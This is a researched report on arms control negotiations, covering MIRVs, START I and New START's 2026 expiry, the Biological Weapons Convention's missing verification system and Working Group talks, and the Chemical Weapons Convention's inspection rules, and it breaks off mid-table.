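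Satellites can photograph a silo but cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, rejects this as the reason the two sides did not ban MIRVs, the systems that let one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. A missile has to release several warheads in flight tests before anyone will rely on it, and each side could watch the other's tests from outside the country. A ban on testing MIRVs would therefore have needed no inspectors, and an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration so. Krepon thinks the White House wanted the weapons as a cheap answer to the 200 to 300 missiles the Soviet Union was building each year.

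The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had a similar recollection. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), he wrote that the Americans tied a MIRV ban to on-site inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviet counter-offer, which was no more generous, would have banned producing and deploying MIRVs but not testing them. This would have let Soviet engineers catch up while the Americans were barred from producing or deploying their own.

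MIRV technology advanced faster than the treaty, but the negotiators knew about it and left it out. It is less clear whether they could have done otherwise. William Hyland, an aide to Henry Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence and then won Soviet agreement.

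SALT II, which never entered into force, would have addressed this omission by capping launchers of MIRVed missiles. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would have counted as having them, a rule suited to monitoring by satellite. The first treaty in force to limit the number of strategic warheads was START I, which took effect in December 1994, more than 24 years after the United States first deployed MIRVs.

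### Nine years for START I

The START I talks opened in Geneva in June 1982. They broke off at the end of 1983, when the Soviet delegation declined to set a date for the next round because of the American missiles in Europe. When they resumed in March 1985, the Soviet Union would not cut its missiles unless the United States restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to shoot down missiles, partly from space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, but they left without a deal because they disagreed over the defence programme. The Soviet Union did not drop its demand for restrictions on the programme until September 1989.

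By December 1987 the two sides had settled nearly all the main numbers, but they needed another 43 months to finish the text. They had to decide how many warheads to assign to each type of missile and how to count bombers, which might carry one bomb or twenty. They also had to work out how to track mobile missiles and what flight-test data each side would hand over. They found no acceptable way to verify nuclear cruise missiles on ships, so they left these out of the treaty and covered them with separate political declarations.

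The INF Treaty made it easier for the START negotiators to agree on inspections. In that 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections for the first time in a nuclear arms agreement with the United States, and inspectors from both countries were already visiting missile bases by the time the START negotiators reached the subject. START I went much further, with a dozen kinds of inspection, and ran to several hundred pages with its annexes.

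Five months after START I was signed, the Soviet Union broke up and left strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four became parties through an extra protocol in May 1992. Russia then waited to bring the treaty into force until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, in December 1994. Very little of the 40-month delay between signature and entry into force was due to the contents of START I.

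### Eleven months for New START

In April 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev ordered work on a replacement for START I, which was due to expire that December. Delegations met for the first full round in May. Gottemoeller, who had been a junior State Department representative in the START I talks, led the American side. Both delegations included people who had inspected the other country's bases.

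The New START negotiators could start from START I's definitions of a launcher, a heavy bomber and a deployed missile, and from databases that the two sides had been exchanging for 15 years. They also knew what inspectors needed to see and what a base commander would object to. This made it easier to reduce the dozen kinds of inspection to two.

New START fixed a known weakness in START I, which assigned each type of missile the largest number of warheads it had been tested with. Every Soviet SS-18 therefore counted as ten, however many it carried. Under New START, each side declared the actual number on each missile, and inspectors could choose a missile and look at its covered front end to check.

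Obama and Medvedev agreed on ranges for New START's main limits in July 2009 and signed the treaty nine months later. The equivalent stage of START I took 43 months, but that overstates the difference, because the Soviet Union was holding out over missile defence for almost half of that time. After it stopped in September 1989, the negotiators needed another 22 months, part of which they spent on a dispute about a separate treaty on conventional forces. The work inherited from START I probably saved the New START negotiators about a year.

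In the New START talks, Russia wanted limits on American missile defences but got little more than a sentence in the preamble acknowledging that offence and defence are connected. The dispute helped push the talks past December, when START I expired. Inspections stopped until New START took effect 14 months later, though the two governments said they would continue to act in the spirit of the old treaty in the meantime.

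### Eight days in 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union made their quickest cuts without negotiating. After hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials began to worry about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its land-based short-range missiles, and would take tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October.

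No treaty had ever limited these weapons. The two presidents announced cuts to thousands of them within eight days, about two months after signing a treaty that had taken nine years to negotiate. They could move this quickly because each could order the cuts alone and neither gave up weapons that his military still valued highly. By July 1992 the United States had brought home the weapons it had promised to withdraw.

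The presidents had not agreed on inspections, an exchange of figures or a definition of what counted. American officials have since said that Russia did not do everything it promised, but they have no right to check. The dispute continues. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that in February 2026 the American under-secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticized New START for leaving them out.

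### What a commission can settle

SALT I had a Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both sides met in private to deal with questions about how the agreements worked. Later treaties copied the idea, including New START, whose Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

In the New START commission, the two sides could agree to change the treaty's protocol without an amendment, and so without going back to the Senate or the Russian parliament, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. They used the commission to decide each year how many missile tests to exchange data on, for example. Either side could also use it to ask whether a new kind of weapon should count under the treaty. The commission is about as close as the two countries have come to a standing procedure for keeping an arms treaty up to date.

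The commission could not change the main limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, add tactical weapons, or extend the treaty. It had no way to settle a dispute if the two sides kept disagreeing. For years, Russia complained to the commission that it could not confirm that the United States had disabled some submarine launch tubes and bombers no longer counted toward the limits, and it never got an answer it accepted.

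The commission also could not make either country attend. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting in Cairo about restarting them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended the data exchanges and the commission's meetings. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, since the treaty had no provision for one, but inspections did not resume.

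### The expiry of New START

New START was to last ten years, and the American and Russian presidents could extend it once, by up to five years. Biden and Putin extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Any further extension would have needed an amendment, which would have required 67 votes in the Senate.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the limits for another year, which required no ratification. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and in January Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026). Officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding but did not announce one.

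New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and American officials said that future limits must cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China declined to join disarmament talks, saying that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

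Talks on a replacement had still not begun in December. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

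The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue for more than 15 years without tangible results on disarmament.

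### The price of an end date

For 17 years, from October 1977, when SALT I's Interim Agreement ran out, until December 1994, when START I took effect, no treaty in force limited American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range missiles and bombers. Many reports of New START's expiry, including one by the Associated Press (2026), were therefore not quite right to say that the two largest arsenals were without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

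For about half of that time it made little difference. Shortly before SALT I expired, each government announced it would keep to the limits if the other did, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. They treated the unratified SALT II in much the same way until May 1986, when Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violating it, said the United States would no longer be guided by the SALT limits. Restraint can therefore continue past a treaty's end date if both governments want it to, though in 1977 they were already negotiating a successor.

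Finite terms also make it easier to reach an agreement. The United States could accept fewer missiles than the Soviet Union in 1972 partly because the agreement was to last only five years, and START I's end date gave the New START negotiators a deadline. Treaties without an end date may not last either. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

But a government that wants to leave a permanent treaty has to give notice, state its reasons and defend them to its allies. New START was due to expire, so the United States could let it lapse by leaving a letter unanswered. Because the treaty allowed only one extension, even if both presidents had wanted to keep its limits, they would have had to choose between an informal promise and an agreement that needed a Senate vote. An informal promise would not have restored inspections, which Russia had already stopped.

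The gap in inspections will probably make a new treaty slower to negotiate. When New START was being negotiated in 2009, both delegations could draw on people who had spent years inspecting missiles under START I, which was still in force. The last New START inspection was in March 2020, and experienced inspectors are retiring or moving to other jobs.

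## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification system

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its parties, now about 190 states, from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. No inspectors check whether they comply. Negotiators finished the treaty quickly, partly because they left verification out, and governments have been trying to add it since the early 1990s.

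### From proposal to treaty

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and many kept the right to retaliate in kind. In the summer of 1968, Britain suggested that the disarmament committee in Geneva take up biological weapons before chemical ones. Armies had used gas on a large scale and still held stocks of it, while hardly any relied on biological weapons, so the British expected a biological weapons ban to be easier to negotiate. They presented a draft treaty in July 1969.

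The Soviet Union, its allies and most non-aligned countries wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They feared that governments would lose interest in banning chemical weapons once they had banned biological ones. Their fear was reasonable, since the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993.

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. American officials had concluded that germ weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Such weapons might also be cheap enough for poorer countries, so the United States had an interest in nobody having them.

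In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and in August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. The last stage took only about four months because the United States had already renounced biological weapons and the Soviet Union, as later became clear, did not intend to give up its own. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in December by 110 votes to none, and governments began signing it on 10 April 1972.

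The negotiators also avoided the argument over inspections that had held up the test ban. The British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate reports of biological weapons use, but the final text dropped even that provision. A party that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

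The convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. The US Senate delayed ratification while it argued with the administration over whether a different treaty, the Geneva Protocol, covered the tear gas and herbicides American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate approved both treaties in December 1974, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

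### The secret Soviet programme

Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Researchers who later traced the victims counted at least 66 deaths, while the American official Christopher Ford puts the toll at more than 100 in New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to visit the plant, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto.

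Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. Using his information, British and American specialists visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied that any of the work was for weapons.

President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped within a few years. According to New Paradigms Forum, Russia has never properly declared that the programme ended, and Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it existed.

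Inspectors might have made the Soviet germ weapons programme harder to hide, but the Soviet Union would not have accepted them in 1971, and the realistic alternative was probably no convention at all. Still, for 17 years after the signing, the other parties had no way to challenge the programme, which was the largest of its kind ever built, even though the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors.

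### Why biology is harder to inspect than missiles

Governments can use satellites to count missile silos, but not to see what is growing inside a building. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants can also compare how much of a substance goes into a process with how much comes out, a method called material balance. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A weapons maker can grow a large batch from a single vial in days and sterilise the tank before inspectors arrive.

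The equipment is dual-use. A fermenter that makes vaccine or animal feed can also make anthrax, and a laboratory that tests a vaccine against anthrax needs live anthrax. Inspectors who find a dangerous germ therefore still have to work out what it was meant for.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had wider powers than any arms control treaty provides. Iraq still hid its germ weapons from them, and passed off its main production plant as an animal feed factory. But the inspectors found from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germ agents, and in August, after a senior official defected, that it had loaded them into weapons. So inspections can work, but these took four years and had the backing of the Security Council and economic sanctions.

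Researchers are now looking for better methods. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a project at two universities in Hamburg to monitor industrial fermentation without revealing the company's process. An AI model learns the normal readings for a bacterial strain and raises an alert if they change, which might mean someone has swapped in a strain that makes a harmful agent. The work is at an early stage and would help only at plants inspectors already knew about.

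The research group VERTIC and King's College London borrowed a technique from nuclear safeguards. They mapped the steps from obtaining a germ to turning it into a weapon and listed what an outsider could observe at each step. They then checked whether the convention's existing information exchanges would pick up these signs, and found that they would miss some of them.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

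The parties to the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly forms about their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and similar facilities. States have no legal duty to send the forms, and nobody checks them. By December 2025, a record 117 states had sent one that year.

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, later nicknamed VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group worked through 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, some on site and some from a distance. Its report cautiously concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. CBW Events notes that the parties have not examined the science of verification thoroughly since.

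The parties then set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and it began work in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have sent inspectors on short visits to randomly chosen declared sites. If a party suspected a violation, it could have asked for a full investigation, subject to a vote of the organisation's executive council.

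On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The government objected mainly that the protocol would catch very few cheats, because far more buildings could hold a weapons programme than any list could cover, and a cheat would use an unlisted one. Supporters, including most European governments, replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that a false declaration would be easier to prove than a hidden weapon.

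The United States also argued that visits would put trade secrets at risk, and American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company's most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria, which an inspector could carry away in a small sample. Supporters answered that the host would control what visitors saw and could cover equipment or refuse to give samples. That control would protect trade secrets, but it strengthened the first American objection because visitors would learn less.

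The last objection was that declarations and visits might show an enemy which diseases American troops could not yet be protected against. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, both to study the threat. Supporters of the protocol thought states should have to declare exactly this kind of project, since from outside it looks much like a weapons programme.

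The Americans were largely right that the protocol would not have caught a country that cheated carefully. But they offered no comparable alternative, and their own negotiators had weakened the draft somewhat by pressing for fewer declarations and less intrusive visits.

Other countries also had objections. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the last stages of the talks, has recalled that the parties still disagreed widely on many fundamental points. But the group worked by consensus, so the American decision was enough to stop the talks. CBW Events points out that several delegates wanted to carry on and could have done so under a different rule. Their protocol would then have lacked the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Supporters of the test ban had accepted a similar loss in 1996 when they took their text to the General Assembly, but few governments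 wanted to do so in 2001.

### A broad ban and a slow review of the science

Although the verification talks failed, the convention's ban has covered genetic engineering, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and synthetic viruses without an amendment. It can do so because it restricts agents by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs. Under its "general purpose criterion", states may have a biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin or method of production, only for peaceful or protective purposes and only in types and amounts that fit those purposes. The negotiators finished this wording before scientists had learned to grow spliced DNA in bacteria.

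So, at least on paper, the ban on biological weapons applies to a new technology immediately, without any change to the rule. The ban also covers much more than human disease. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that efforts to strengthen the convention should address threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as threats that AI makes possible.

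This breadth makes compliance hard to verify, because whether something is legal depends on its purpose, which inspectors find hardest to establish. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from an American defence university, adds that a modern weapon may be less an object than a chain of design software, mail-order DNA and repeated experiments. The pieces may be in several countries, and each can look innocent by itself.

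Governments can also try to narrow the definition. In December 2025, Iran suggested leaving any new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect to the Chemical Weapons Convention. If chemical weapons diplomats in turn left them to the Biological Weapons Convention, neither treaty would cover them.

Even with a broad ban, governments need to know which developments are dangerous so that they can update their own laws and controls. The parties review the science briefly at their review conferences every five years, and have no standing body of scientists to advise them in between. Meyer, who now chairs the talks on strengthening the convention, warned in August 2026 that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature.

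### The Working Group of 2022

In December 2022 the ninth review conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention, with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Its mandate covers seven topics: scientific cooperation and aid, developments in science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country that suffers an attack, and the treaty's organisation and funding. The conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, called "mechanisms", one to review science and technology and the other to organise cooperation in peaceful biology.

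On verification, the Working Group's draft would only create another working group to study possible measures, including legally binding ones. The new group would meet for 20 days a year after the next review conference in 2027. CBW Events estimates that proper negotiations on a verification system might follow the 2032 conference. When Russia asked which organisation should eventually manage the cooperation money, other delegates replied that a new BWC organisation was at least a decade away, even if talks on one began immediately.

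#### Two linked mechanisms

Article X of the convention gives parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues explain that, without a protocol or an institution to define this right, each state decides for itself how much it owes the others. Many developing countries think Article X should bring them more aid and fewer refusals of export licences. Some governments say it rules out economic sanctions. Exporting states insist on their right to refuse a sale that might help someone build a weapon.

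The science body mainly interests governments worried about security, and the cooperation body mainly interests those that want technology and training, so neither group will let the other get its preferred body first. Delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

The link slows both bodies down. The disputes over the cooperation body concern who pays, whether countries that receive aid should cover part of the cost, and whether donors get a seat on its steering group. These questions have nothing to do with science advice, but the science body has to wait until the delegates settle them. However, the promise of a cooperation mechanism was one of the main reasons governments agreed to the Working Group in 2022, so supporters of the science body would probably lose votes they need if they separated the two now. The World Health Organization faces a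 similar trade-off in its pandemic agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for rules on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

The two bodies nearly started sooner. In 2024, many states wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt both at once. Russia blocked this near the end of the December 2024 session, relying on an interpretation of the group's mandate that most other states did not share. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, put their own interpretation on record, but they could not proceed without consensus.

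#### How far the text has got

The review conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025. That December, delegates went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached only page 21 when time ran out. They had agreed on about half of it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned them that failure would probably delay any results until 2028 at the earliest.

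The share of agreed text rose to about 75% in February 2026 (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026) and to 93.5% in August (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). These figures overstate how close the group is to success, because the agreement is provisional and any state can go back on it if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal meetings a few weeks earlier.

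The remaining text also contains the hardest disputes. In August Meyer set three of them aside so that other work could continue:

- whether the new bodies should take every decision by consensus
- how much the parties' annual meeting may decide between review conferences
- what to say about sanctions

Delegates made some progress on trade restrictions later that week, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* still describes controls on transfers as deeply contested. In a newer dispute, the United States alone objected to letting the cooperation fund take contributions from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it probably wouldn't contribute either if the EU could not.

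The dispute over whether the annual meeting can take decisions matters most for speed. Some governments hold that only a review conference can, so a question that one conference fails to settle has to wait five years for the next. But the annual meeting has taken such a decision before. The 2016 conference could not agree on a work programme and handed the job to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one. At the annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, however, Russia objected to the arrangements for observers, and the parties could discuss only procedure.

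Guthrie writes that most delegations supported the package and that Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections. He says he can't tell whether Russia's many amendments were meant to improve the text or to use up time. The American objections in 2026 show that a new government can change which states object.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process might collapse, because governments would not repeat four years of work.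 Some delegates were already talking privately about using a different forum. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice because it has no article on cooperation, so delegates would not have to balance two mechanisms.

| Effort | First proposal to start of talks | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | New technology to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
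| The convention | Mid-1968 to July 1969: about 1 year | July 1969 to December 1971: 2 years 5 months | December 1971 to March 1975: 3 years 3 months | None needed, because the ban covers new techniques |
| Verification protocol | September 1991 to January 1995: 3 years 4 months | January 1995 to July 2001: 6 years 6 months, without agreement | – | – |
| Working Group | Set up in December 2022, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty | – | – | – |

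### Designs for a science body

Diplomats began with two models for the science body and ended up combining them.

| Design | Who takes part | Who chooses them | Likely strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small board | A limited number of experts, acting for themselves | A senior official, from states' nominations | Independent and quick to work | States without a member may distrust it |
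| Open body | Experts from every state that wants to send them | Each government | Wide support | Large, and more exposed to politics |
| Hybrid, as in the draft | An open Review Group and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts | For the committee, probably the review conference, from a list drawn up by the body's chair | A small group does the work and every state has a say | A review conference has to agree on the members |

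The closest model for a small board is the 25-member one that advises the Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation. The organisation's head picks the members, but the BWC has no organisation and so no such official. In 2025 Meyer suggested that the president of the review conference choose the board's members. By February 2026 delegates were leaning towards having the science body's chair draw up a list, which the conference would adopt as a package. Somebody would then have to appoint the chair before the body existed.

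For fast-moving technology, the useful parts of the design are those that let scientists report between conferences. In August, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation. That would cut the longest wait for an official assessment from five years to one.

The draft also provides for temporary working groups on particular subjects, which could meet at 60 days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. Delegates spent much of February arguing about who could set one up. Some wanted only a review conference to have that power, which could delay the study of a new technique by years. The February draft offered a shortcut, in which the chair would propose a group in writing and the group would go ahead unless a party objected. This resembles tacit acceptance but is weaker, because a single objection would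 stop the group for everyone, not just for the objecting state.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the scientists should have to reach consensus. A consensus rule would let one expert block a warning that all the others supported. Many of the states that asked for consensus said they would accept reports that set out the different views. According to UNIDIR, members of existing boards told an August meeting in Geneva that recording dissent openly is legitimate and often more useful.

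The body would only give advice, but that may be most of what is missing, since the convention already bans the hostile use of any new technique. A government that accepted the advice could tighten its own laws without waiting for an amendment, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments that did not want to act could still ignore the advice.

### The American proposal for AI verification

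On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had ended the verification talks in 2001. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the White House and the State Department published no document explaining the plan, and that the United States submitted no paper on it to the Working Group.

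The details were due at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and a closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided a campaigner's questions about how to prepare an AI system for verification or show that it worked.

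To find a hidden programme, an AI system would need data that governments keep secret, and a shared system might leak it. It would also need information from inside laboratories, which no state currently has to provide. Users often cannot see how a model reached its answer, so a state accused on the basis of that answer could easily reject it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that such a system cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare the information they already share.

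The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism about AI among BWC experts, none of whom expected it to fill the verification gap alone. Carnegie argued that the experts had focused on the technical flaws and missed a political opportunity, since an American president was now asking for verification.

There has been little sign of an opening since then. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the planned group on verification look only at the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, and many delegations resisted. On 17 August, in the Working Group, the American delegation questioned the draft's references to "legally-binding" verification measures. Two days later the United States held another event in Geneva, this time with Germany, which UNODA lists as "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools".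 The event's description, which did not mention verification, covered near-term, practical uses and left more ambitious ones until the models and the data improve.

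## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its procedure for changing the list of chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliged its parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and they took another 20 years to agree on one. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has 193 parties, bans making, keeping and using these weapons and requires states that have them to destroy them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the destruction. The parties can change some of the technical rules without another round of ratification, and have done so three times.

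### Sixteen years without a mandate to draft

The disarmament committee in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on its agenda in 1968, partly because American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Between 1972 and 1978 its members submitted about 60 papers on chemical weapons, including draft treaties from the Soviet bloc, Japan and Britain. But the committee never set up a group to negotiate a treaty. According to Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, a history by a British diplomat who helped set up the OPCW, the main obstacle was on-site inspection, which Western governments demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected outright.

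The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, tried to settle the matter between themselves, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They announced talks in July 1974, began them two years later and stopped in July 1980 without a joint draft. But they had agreed on several parts of the later treaty, including a ten-year period for destroying stocks and controls on precursors, the ingredients for the weapons. They had also agreed that one state could ask to inspect another, though the other could refuse.

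According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the Geneva committee set up a working group in 1980 but limited it to defining the issues for negotiation. The committee's members widened the group's mandate in stages, and in 1984 they gave a full committee the job of negotiating a text. States therefore spent about 16 years without a clear mandate to draft a treaty, and then about eight and a half years drafting it.

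The Iran-Iraq War gave the talks some urgency. In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General confirmed that mustard gas and nerve agent had been used. The next month the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but FAS notes that it became the basis for the negotiations. Delegates used its structure for their "rolling text", a joint draft that they updated every session. They recorded reservations in footnotes and put disputed wording in square brackets, where a single delegation's objection was enough to keep it.

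### Inspections anywhere, at short notice

The American draft allowed challenge inspections only at sites that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet state owned its entire chemical industry, so the draft would have opened every Soviet plant to inspectors and exempted most American ones.

Soviet leaders gave way on inspections in stages. In February 1984 they agreed to let inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons stocks. In August 1987 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference on Disarmament that his country would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. In an interview published by the oral history project ADST, an American negotiator recalled not believing a Soviet counterpart's first offer of surprise inspections.

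Western governments then had to decide how much inspection they wanted at home. By this time the negotiators knew that private factories could also make chemical weapons, so inspectors would need access to any site at any time. American officials worried that inspectors would see military secrets unrelated to chemicals, such as those of the stealth aircraft, which had only just come out of years of secret development. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed more protection for the inspected state, which some delegations saw as a retreat. Western governments had probably found it easier to demand unlimited access while they expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

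Practice inspections helped the negotiators find a compromise. British officials ran six at highly secret sites and in 1990 proposed "managed access", under which the host lets inspectors in but may hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. Other governments also ran practice inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists 13 papers on them, from countries as different as Iran, New Zealand and the United States. Poland and the Soviet Union reported on one they held jointly.

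Even so, governments were still far apart in 1992. The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf von Wagner, described their positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Some wanted to give the host only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and somebody had suggested six months. One group wanted no political body to review a request beforehand, while another wanted two-thirds of the OPCW's Executive Council to approve it first.

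Under the final rules, a state that suspects another of cheating can ask for an inspection of any site, and it doesn't have to name the site until 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to go ahead. Once the inspectors arrive, they and the host have 24 hours to agree on the site's boundary. If they can't agree, the host decides.

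The inspectors must reach the boundary within 36 hours of landing, and can then watch who and what leaves. Inside, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to a search for listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the compromise was not tested against a determined host in that time.

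### Trade secrets

Routine inspections of ordinary factories were a separate problem, because almost any large chemical plant uses something that could help make a weapon. The negotiators sorted the most worrying chemicals into three schedules:

| List | What is on it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and their main ingredients, with few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin |
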